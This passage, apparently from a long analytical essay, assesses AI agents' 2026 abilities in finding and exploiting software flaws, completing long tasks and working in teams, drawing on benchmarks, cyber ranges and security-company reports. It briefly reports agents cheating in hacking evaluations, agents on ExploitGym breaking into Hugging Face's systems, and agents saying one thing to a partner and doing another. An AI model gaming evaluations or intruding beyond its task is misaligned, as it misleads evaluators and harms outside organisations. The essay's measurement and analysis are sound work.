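Whether the threshold has been crossed also depends on the baseline. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy compares progress with the average from 2018 to 2024, while METR used a later period. METR cautions that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case doubling that rate would be less of an achievement. The policy's threshold was also defined by how much computing power a model's training is effectively worth, which an index of easily checked tasks does not measure.

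Outsiders can't resolve this for themselves. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the information could help other developers. METR does disclose when its conclusions rest on hidden evidence, which helps, but the public still has very little with which to check METR's judgement on this question.

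### What forecasters rarely ask

Forecasters and companies pay very unequal attention to the four abilities, with the most going to finding vulnerabilities. The 2025 survey asked a measurable question based on Cybench, OpenAI's thresholds mention zero-days directly, and the LEAP panel has forecast losses from cybercrime. For 2026, the median expert forecast of losses reported to the FBI was $31 billion if AI advances rapidly and $25 billion if it advances slowly. These losses depend on criminals and defenders as well as on what agents can do, so they are weak evidence of whether an agent can find a flaw unaided.

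Time horizons cover part of what people mean by a multi-step project. They measure performance on a single well-specified piece of work, and are weak evidence of whether several agents can divide up a job and fix each other's mistakes over several weeks. The State of AI Report's prediction about an autonomous research team is one of the few forecasts about a group of agents.

Forecasting questions about money usually measure something related to an AI agent's ability to earn it, rather than the ability itself. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggested testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million, but forecasting panels have mostly asked about the revenue of AI companies. The LEAP panel's closest question was when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median forecaster in every group gave this a 5% chance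 by the end of 2027, so it would carry 4.3 bits of surprise if it happened by then. But people could still be making all the decisions at those companies, and an agent could run a profitable small shop by itself for years without affecting the answer.

The published forecasts and thresholds almost entirely omit institutions. Neither the company thresholds above nor the panel's published questions on time horizons, research, risks and benefits concern agents that make rules for each other. The State of AI Report comes closest, predicting that a regulator or stock exchange will blame an unusual price movement on correlated orders from many people's trading agents. At most, that would be evidence of a shared habit, and it might only show that the agents run on the same model. The report also predicts that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for agents' purchases, but people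 would write and enforce that rule.

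## Finding software flaws in benchmarks, real code and recorded attacks

Of the four abilities, finding vulnerabilities is the easiest to test, because a computer can often check the result. Benchmarks show how often agents fail, but they use flaws that people have already found. Searches of software in current use can turn up new flaws, but nobody can count the ones the agents missed. Attacks recorded by security companies show what criminals do with agents, though the companies probably catch careless criminals more often.

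### Benchmarks made of old flaws

To make a benchmark, researchers choose flaws that have already been fixed and restore the versions of the programs that still had them. In *CyberGym* (2025), which covers 1,507 flaws in 188 software projects, the agent gets the program's code and a written description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. The best agents succeeded on about 20% of the flaws in June 2025. The same work also turned up 34 zero-days and 18 patches that hadn't fully fixed the original flaw, so an agent finding a zero-day in 2026 wouldn't be unprecedented. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) widened the test to the whole job of finding a flaw, triggering it and writing the patch, using 920 flaws from 139 projects.

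*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can take the harder step of turning a flaw into an exploit, a working attack that uses it. Its 898 flaws come from ordinary programs, from the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and from V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. For each flaw, the agent gets the program's code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw. The researchers hide a freshly generated secret that the agent can reach only by running code with powers it isn't supposed to have. If the agent submits the secret, a second AI agent reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the first one used the intended flaw. The researchers compared two such judges with human experts on 58 attempts. One judge agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56.

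| Model | Got the secret | Used the intended flaw | Still worked with standard defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

The official score is the number of exploits that used the intended flaw. Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 on that score, but the two were nearly level at getting the secret by any route. The official score makes the comparison fair because every model faces the same task, but it also penalises an agent for finding an easier way in, which a real attacker would use. The programs were old versions, so the models may have read about some of the other flaws rather than discovered them.

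The last column is the most relevant to real attacks. Defences that most computers already use stopped more than two thirds of Mythos Preview's exploits and more than four fifths of GPT-5.5's. But each agent had only one two-hour attempt per flaw. When the researchers gave Mythos Preview six hours, it was still adding successes at the end. Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, so the highest possible score is unknown.

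Those results are from May 2026, and newer models have made at least one similar test useless. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which also tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI made a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August. Astra did much better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and also used two zero-days. The new test is small and covers only one program, but memorized answers are unlikely to explain the zero-days.

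Agents can also cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. That month, agents working on ExploitGym broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A tester who looks only at the final answer could count such a run as a success at the assigned task.

Researchers can score attacks on smart contracts in dollars because these blockchain programs hold and move money. Anthropic and MATS, a research training programme, built SCONE-bench from 405 contracts exploited between 2020 and 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions* reports that models from 2025 took up to $4.6 million in simulation. The researchers then gave agents 2,849 new contracts with no known flaws, and the agents found two flaws. GPT-5 earned $3,694 in simulated revenue and cost about $3,476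 to run, leaving a profit of about $218.

GPT-5 would have lost money if it had missed the more valuable flaw, so we can't infer much from the fact that it made a profit. Checking a contract cost about $1.22, and halving that cost would have raised the profit ninefold, to $1,956. A cheaper model can therefore make a barely profitable attack much more profitable, even if it is no better at finding flaws.

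### Targets with no planted flaw

A tester can also give an agent a goal without knowing how the agent could reach it, provided a computer can check the result. AISI has moved in this direction with its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to break into. The designers of its earlier ranges built in a route. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in six of ten attempts and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the company attack in three of ten.

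AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-defended network with no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* attributes the early end of GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run to an unrelated infrastructure problem. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

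Twelve successes in twelve attempts is good evidence that the agent is reliable on this network. An agent with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding all twelve times, so the true rate here is probably above 78%. It could be much lower on a network that someone else built.

A setup error made the test easier than AISI intended by letting the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections, and no people were watching the network. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security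 Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his view that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

AISI built Zero Energy and was surprised when an OpenAI model solved it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to remain a challenge for much longer." In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task an agent could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend as well. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that progress in 2026 outran AISI's forecasts even though AISI kept raising them. Its staff guessed too low despite having more data on these models than almost anyone. AISI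 doesn't seem to have published a probability that a model would solve Zero Energy by December, so we can't convert its surprise into bits.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gives agents goals to meet on real, current software and devices. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model met 86 of 226 goals, while GPT-5.6 Sol met 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
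|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular's staff predicted how hard each goal would be, and their predictions don't match the results very well. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard goals than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard goals than on the medium ones. What specialists find hard may be a poor guide to what agents find hard. If so, forecasts based on human difficulty will often be wrong about which target agents will succeed against first.

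Astra found several zero-days during these tests, including one in a widely used database and one in a common browser's code engine. Irregular concluded that the model's abilities didn't extend to fully hardened targets. OpenAI concluded otherwise, reporting that Astra had taken control of a computer through a hardened browser and had gone from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. An important difference is that Irregular had switched off a browser protection that Astra got past in OpenAI's test. OpenAI also describes its tests as expert-led, without saying how much the experts contributed. I'd put more weight on Irregular's numbers for measuring unaided success, and on OpenAI's for measuring what the model can do when experts guide it.

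### Searching code that people use

People were using AI to search real code for flaws well before 2026. Google's Big Sleep agent found one in the SQLite database in 2024. In 2025, finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, found real flaws as well as the ones the organisers had planted.

Anthropic began a much larger effort, Project Glasswing, in April 2026, giving about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to search their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that most partners had each found hundreds of flaws of high or critical severity, with more than 10,000 in total. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and judged the rate of false reports to be lower than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it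 had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would be added.

Anthropic itself also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 flaws, and the table below covers those it rated as serious.

| Stage reached by late May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw as serious | 6,202 |
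| People checked it | 1,752 |
| It was real | 1,587 |
| It was real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported it to the project | 530 |
| The project fixed it | 75 |

The last two rows include some flaws that Anthropic passed on unchecked because the projects had asked it to. Six outside security firms did most of the checking. About 9% of the reported flaws they examined weren't real, and another 28% were real but less serious than Mythos Preview had rated them. Anthropic expects nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 to prove serious if the rest are like those already checked. The update doesn't explain how the 1,752 checked flaws were chosen, and if the checkers began with the most convincing reports, the real total will be lower.

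The drop from 530 to 75 has several causes. Software makers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it, and most of that time hadn't passed. Anthropic also thinks it missed some fixes. But serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and open-source maintainers are often volunteers. Several told Anthropic that they had too little time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. These accounts come through Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its model finds more flaws than people can handle, but they fit the numbers. On the strict definition of a qualitative change, human labour may no longer limit finding flaws in these projects, but it still limits confirming and fixing them.

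Maintainers also receive many poor AI-written reports. A report that takes little effort to write can take an expert hours to reject. After the makers of the programming language PHP patched two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared that didn't work. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* describes how security specialists had to check each one. So we shouldn't judge agents' ability by the number of flaws they report unless we also know how many were false.

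In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than other models, found it odd that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. The low number of patches is weak evidence that the flaws aren't real, because outside firms had confirmed most of those they checked and the 90 days weren't up. Schneier's doubt about the comparison between models is better supported. Mozilla's tenfold increase came from a different version of Firefox, and perhaps from a much longer search. ExploitGym did compare models under similar conditions, but it tested exploiting flaws rather than finding them. Anthropic itself writes that many generally available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. It also doesn't say what the searches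 cost, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to higher spending.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Some flaws that agents found in 2026 were in the mathematics that protects data rather than in any one program. In November, Google DeepMind announced that its agents had found two weaknesses in RSA, a common method of encryption and digital signature, when it uses 1024-bit keys. Such keys are obsolete, and modern systems use 2048 bits or more. According to the Russian-language article *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), one attack forges signatures under certain conditions and is 1,600 times better than the best earlier one. The other makes it 30 times cheaper, on average, to break each further key when an attacker is breaking many. In the article's headline, the 1,600 refers to the speed of the research, but in its text it refers to the attack.

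Agents guided by experts improved on the published attacks, but it is harder to say how much of the work the agents did. DeepMind worked with researchers at the University of California, San Diego and the French institute Inria, and specialists supervised the agents through short cycles of work and checking. The specialists may have contributed by choosing the problem, rejecting bad ideas or suggesting good ones.

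The claim that the model worked independently is stronger for two results from July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new way to attack a simplified form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that each result cost roughly $100,000. By Anthropic's account, its researchers mostly managed the project, wrote simple prompts and checked the results. Neither attack affects systems in use, so both matter mainly as evidence of what the model can discover.

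A social media rumour in late November that an AI company had broken RSA with 2048-bit keys appears to have been false, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. On 30 November, Anthropic instead announced an algorithm that had lowered the company's long-term confidence in two standards meant to resist quantum computers, but that posed no practical threat to current systems.

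### Attacks that security companies recorded

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminal group behind it planned to use it widely, but its own mistakes probably hindered that plan. People still directed that operation. In August, an attacker who probably used AI to build and test exploits hit hundreds of organisations through flaws in PaperCut, a print management program. The campaign started four days after the flaws became public, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*.

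On 16 November, Google described an AI system that carried out cyberattacks without needing a person at any stage. It watched for patches to widely used software, worked out what each patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Google's investigators called the system exploit_agent and found it on an unprotected server, next to data stolen from victims. The operators wrote notes in Russian and seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

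This is less surprising than the word "first" suggests. The system worked from flaws that patches had already revealed, and a patch shows roughly where the mistake was. In their main tests, Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a description and a triggering input but not the patch, and it still produced 157 exploits. Six months later, anyone who knew of that result should have thought it likely that some criminal would connect a capable model to a list of new patches. Nobody seems to have published a forecast of this exact event. If a well-informed person had given it a 70% chance of happening by the end of 2026, its surprise would be about half a bit.

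It's also unclear how well the system worked. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google didn't say how many victims there were or explicitly link the stolen data to an exploit the system wrote. Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee went further in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*. She called the case the first Google had identified in which attackers automated everything from finding the flaw to getting into organisations. Even so, we don't know whether the system succeeded once in five attempts or once in 5,000. Google says such tools are fast but easy to notice, and can be unreliable because they invent details. People still built the system, paid for its models and presumably chose the kind of target.

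Symantec's case from October is weaker evidence of success. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company captured instructions for an agent designed to take up to 100,000 actions without approval, including breaking into systems and stealing passwords. Symantec captured them with a decoy that didn't run the attacker's tools, so we don't know whether the agent could do what it was designed to do. Symantec's researchers found no new techniques in the instructions.

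Google also counts the zero-days that attackers use. The monthly count reached 22 in August 2026, up from an average of 11 earlier that year and eight in 2025. If the attacks were independent and the true average were still 11, a month would have 22 or more only about 0.2% of the time. But the attacks aren't independent, since one group may use several zero-days in a campaign, so the rise could still be due to chance. The count also doesn't show who found the flaws or whether AI helped.

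Systems like exploit_agent still matter to defenders because, once a patch is published, attackers can use it to write an exploit against anyone who hasn't installed it. Companies that took a week to install updates used to rely partly on the time it took someone to write an exploit. Haigh now advises companies to fix vulnerabilities within hours.

### How new was the flaw?

Both exploit_agent and Mythos Preview "found vulnerabilities", but they started with very different amounts of help. The scale below sorts the results by how much people already knew about the flaws.

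| Kind of flaw | What the agent has to do | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaw | Use a flaw that someone has described or patched | Official scores on CyberGym, ExploitGym and ExploitBench; the 405 past contract exploits; exploit_agent |
| New flaw of a known type | Find a familiar kind of mistake that nobody has reported | CyberGym's 34 zero-days; the two new contract flaws; probably most of Anthropic's open-source finds |
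| New flaw in heavily audited code | Find something that specialists and their tools have missed for years | Mozilla's 271 flaws; Astra's attacks on a hardened browser and operating system; the RSA and AES results |
| New class of flaw | Find a kind of mistake that nobody had recognised, so that software thought to be safe needs checking again | None so far |

Symantec's agent isn't in the table because nobody saw it attack anything. Zero Energy is hard to place because AISI's specialists had secured the network and knew of no way in, but the network was only months old and hadn't survived years of attacks as Firefox has. I'd count it as finding new flaws of a known type in an unusually well-defended setting. HAWK belongs somewhere near the boundary with heavily audited code, because cryptographers had studied it, but for far less time than RSA or AES.

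Someone who had read *CyberGym* in 2025 would already have expected AI agents to find new flaws of a known type. The larger surprise of 2026 is how many flaws they found in heavily audited code. Opus 4.6 had already found some in Firefox two versions before Mythos Preview found 271, so even in such code the change was in quantity.

Spectre, which researchers published in 2018, is an example of a new class of flaw. A method that processors use to run faster could leak secrets, and the flaw affected chips from several makers. The AES attack comes closest among the results here, since Anthropic describes it as a new way to attack the cipher, but it works only on a weakened version. AISI reported that the Astra models devised new techniques during Zero Energy, but one of those would count as a new class only if it exposed a weakness shared by many systems that AISI didn't build. An agent may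 already have found a new class, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular are withholding details of flaws that aren't yet fixed.

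## Experiments on long projects and teams of agents

GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed more than 15 hours to break into AISI's best-defended network, and an agent has many chances to make a mistake in a run that long. If any mistake ruins the job, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 100 steps only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time.

An agent's chance of finishing a long task depends heavily on how many of its own mistakes it repairs. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of those mistakes. Lasting mistakes then occur on only 0.1% of steps, and the agent finishes a 100-step task 90% of the time. If it repairs only half of its mistakes, it finishes 61% of the time. Checking can also do harm, because an agent may change something that was right. If the agent that repairs nine in ten mistakes also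 spoils one correct step in 200, its success rate drops from 90% to about 55%.

A reliable test helps even more. Suppose the 100 steps fall into ten blocks, and the agent can reliably test whether each block works. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a block works about 90% of the time. With up to three tries at each block, the agent finishes all ten 99% of the time, for about 11% more work.

That calculation assumes that failures are due to chance, so that a second try is as likely to work as the first, but often they aren't. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, and an agent with an independent 50% chance on each run would succeed in all six on only 1.6% of tasks. If GPT-5 succeeds half the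 time on the mixed third, a second try raises its overall success rate from 50% to about 58%, whereas independent failures would give 75%. More tries can't raise the rate above two thirds.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR calculates a time horizon in four steps:

1. People do the tasks. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them generally the same instructions as the agents and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task.
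2. The agent tries each task, and a program scores the result. METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's successes and failures.
4. METR reads off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

ln [ *p* / (1 − *p*) ] = α − β log₂ *t*

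where *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, α reflects how strong the agent is, and β how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% the left side is zero, so *t* = 2^(α/β). At 80% the left side is about 1.39, so *t* = 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

For the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR estimated the 80% point at about 3.1 hours and the 50% point at 16 hours or more. If the 50% point is exactly 16 hours, β is about 0.585, and the curve predicts the following.

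| Task length for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% |
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 3.1 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 64% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 32% |
| 160 hours | 13% |

The same curve would put the 99% time horizon at about four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% figures because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Still, the calculation shows that an agent with a 16-hour time horizon may succeed almost every time only on tasks that take a few minutes.

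If every step carried the same independent risk of a fatal mistake, the 80% point would be about a third of the 50% point, or five hours instead of the actual three. The real curve is flatter, probably because tasks of the same length vary a lot in how hard they are for an agent. GPT-5's results suggest the same.

A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person 16 hours may take an agent an afternoon.

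### When the tasks ran out

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gave OpenAI's o3 a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This change alone cut the estimated doubling time for time horizons since 2023 from 165 days to 131, partly because the new tasks lowered the estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

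Even the larger set soon became too easy. To locate an agent's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks that it completes. Claude Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks, and METR's estimate of 12 hours for it had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the set "nearly saturated".

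METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long. The human times are also least certain for long tasks, because METR had timed people on just five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and used estimates for the others. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it takes almost ten months to go from 8.5 to 55 hours. The result is good evidence that Mythos Preview was far ahead of the models of 2025, but it doesn't reliably measure its lead over Opus 4.6.

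In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new set of tests that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, among them the tests of judgement on which the models did badly. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length is still doubling about every 3.6 months. If this refers to the 50% rate, it fits the earlier figure of 16 hours in April, which would have grown to about 42 by September at that pace. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had given only about a one in five chance that the figure would pass 40 hours by the end of the year.

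METR has also tried measuring money instead of time. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which spending on an agent or on a person would buy the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget and more expensive above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed took contestants about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, and that they spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

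Six models then tried to improve on an entry that people had already refined 78 times, with up to $10,000 for each run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and the trial covers a single project. But it tests whether an agent can keep finding improvements after people have made the easy ones, which time horizons mostly don't measure.

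### Objections to the hours

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are contrived and that the people METR timed are a small, biased sample of its staff's peers. The sample can make the measured times too long or too short. METR thinks its times are longer than professionals would need for equivalent work in their own jobs, because its testers start without knowing the project. But METR averages only the successful attempts. According to a review of the original paper on the blog emptysqua.re, an attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. Leaving out those attempts makes a hard task look shorter than it is.

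An error that affected every task equally wouldn't change the doubling time. If all the human times were three times too long, correcting them would only cut every time horizon to a third. Errors that vary with task length are more serious. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. They also found that tasks of 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of two minutes. An agent can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but their result means that a doubling in one part of the scale may take much less improvement than a doubling in another.

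Naam estimates that the 80% time horizon on real research tasks is only about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous instructions and broken tools, but Naam estimates that benchmarks would predict a horizon 33 times as long. Part of the gap comes from whose work is timed, since an expert who knows a project may be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of about three unexplained.

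Researchers also choose which jobs to give to agents, and they may choose harder ones as agents improve, which would hold down the success rate. Success rates also vary with the kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, and adds that work that looks finished can need a lot of human correction.

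A solution can also pass a project's tests and still not be good enough for the project's owner to accept. SWE-bench is a benchmark made from real problems in open-source software, and it counts a solution as correct if the project's tests pass. METR asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into such projects, to review agents' solutions. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that they rejected half of the solutions that had passed, because of poor code or broken conventions. If they rejected half at every task length, an agent that passed the tests 60% of the time would produce acceptable work 30% of the time, and its acceptance rate would barely reach 50% even on the shortest tasks. These rates understate the agents' ability, since the agents couldn't revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would. But a person would have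 to provide that criticism, and the benchmark score doesn't account for that help.

### One agent against several

None of the tasks in METR's original paper involved working with other agents. Agents in a team can work at the same time, and each can focus on its own part without filling its record with the others' work. But each also has less information about the whole job, and every message takes time and costs money.

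Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program combines their answers. In a centralised team, a lead agent assigns and checks the work. In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the work as equals, and a hybrid team combines these last two approaches. The researchers tested 180 combinations of team, model and task, using models from three companies. They gave the teams and the single agent the same tools and the same total budget of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

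| Kind of task | Effect of using a team instead of one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 81% better with a centralised team |
| Searching the web | 9% better with a decentralised team, almost no change with a centralised one |
| Planning in which each step depends on the last | 39% to 70% worse with every kind of team |

Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs. The planning task involved crafting objects in the game Minecraft, where each action changes what the player has available for the next. Splitting such a task among agents adds messages but no parallel work, and the messages use up tokens that a single agent would have used for planning.

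Independent teams also amplified errors about 17-fold by the researchers' measure. Centralised teams amplified them about fourfold, because the lead agent caught some errors before they reached the answer. On average, teams stopped helping once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks. If that pattern holds, there will be less reason to use teams as models improve, at least until people give the models bigger jobs.

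The equal budgets matter a lot. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several helpers did 90% better than a single agent on an internal test of research questions. It also said that such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and that token use explained most of the variation in results on a similar test. Much of the team's advantage may have come from using more tokens. That can be a good reason to use a team, but it isn't evidence that the agents coordinate well.

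*CooperBench* (2026), by Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, tests coordination more directly. Each of its more than 600 programming tasks requires adding two features to the same piece of software. In one condition, a single agent adds both. In the other, two agents add one each, working in separate copies of the code and messaging each other, and a program then merges their work. An attempt succeeds if the tests for both features pass. Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent doing both jobs.

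The agents used up to a fifth of their budget on messages to each other, which reduced the number of clashing edits but didn't make the whole job more likely to succeed. Some messages were vague or came too late. Agents also said they would do one thing and then did another, or failed to take account of what their partner had told them. The comparison is in one sense unfair to pairs, because the researchers picked features that were likely to conflict and a single agent can see both. But overlapping work is where a team needs to coordinate. Both experiments used models from 2025, so we can learn more from them about what makes teamwork hard than about how well the Astra models would do it.

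### A compiler and a browser

Large demonstrations show what a team of agents can do when its designers can choose a suitable project and keep improving the scaffold. Two from early 2026 became well known. Carlini (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, describes the first in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. A compiler translates a program into instructions a processor can run. Cursor, a programming tools company, describes the second in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026).

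| | C compiler | Web browser |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mainly GPT-5.2 |
| Agents | 16 | Up to hundreds at once |
| Time | About two weeks | About a week |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | No dollar figure; trillions of tokens across Cursor's experiments |
| Code | About 100,000 lines | Over a million lines |
| Result | Could build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor | Could display simple web pages, with visible faults |

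Carlini's 16 agents had no leader and didn't send each other messages. A loop started a new session whenever one ended, almost 2,000 times in all. Each agent picked what seemed the next obvious problem and claimed it by writing a small file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same problem, the version control software rejected the second claim and that agent chose something else. The agents merged each other's changes. Because each session began with no memory of earlier ones, they also kept notes on their progress for later sessions.

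This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which to them was a single enormous task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. To get them past this, Carlini had the scaffold compile most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection of files with the new compiler, so that different agents met different bugs. The agents hadn't managed to divide the problem themselves.

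The compiler passed 99% of one of GCC's demanding test suites. It still relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it compiled ran more slowly than those GCC compiled with all its optimisations switched off. Towards the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini wrote no compiler code, but he chose the project, built the loop and spent much of his effort on tests that the agents could use to find their mistakes. People had also spent decades writing C's specification, test suites and rival compilers, and few projects start with so much help. The result is strong evidence that agents can complete a very large job that can be checked automatically, but weaker evidence about jobs where nobody knows in advance what a correct result looks like.

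Cursor's engineers first tried a team of equals that used locks to stop two agents from changing the same thing. Agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents slowed to the pace of two or three. The engineers then let agents work without locks and rejected any change based on outdated code. That removed the bottleneck, but the agents made small, safe edits and avoided the hard problems. The design that worked gave agents different roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, each worker did only its own task, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue.

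Developers who examined the code soon disputed the browser's quality. They found that many versions didn't compile, and that the browser used existing libraries for some of the work, although Cursor had said it was built from scratch. Later versions compiled and could show recognisable pages. A million lines of code is therefore a poor measure of what the team achieved. Cursor's account of its two failed designs is more informative, because it shows that the same models behaved very differently when people changed the rules for sharing work.

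### The AI Village

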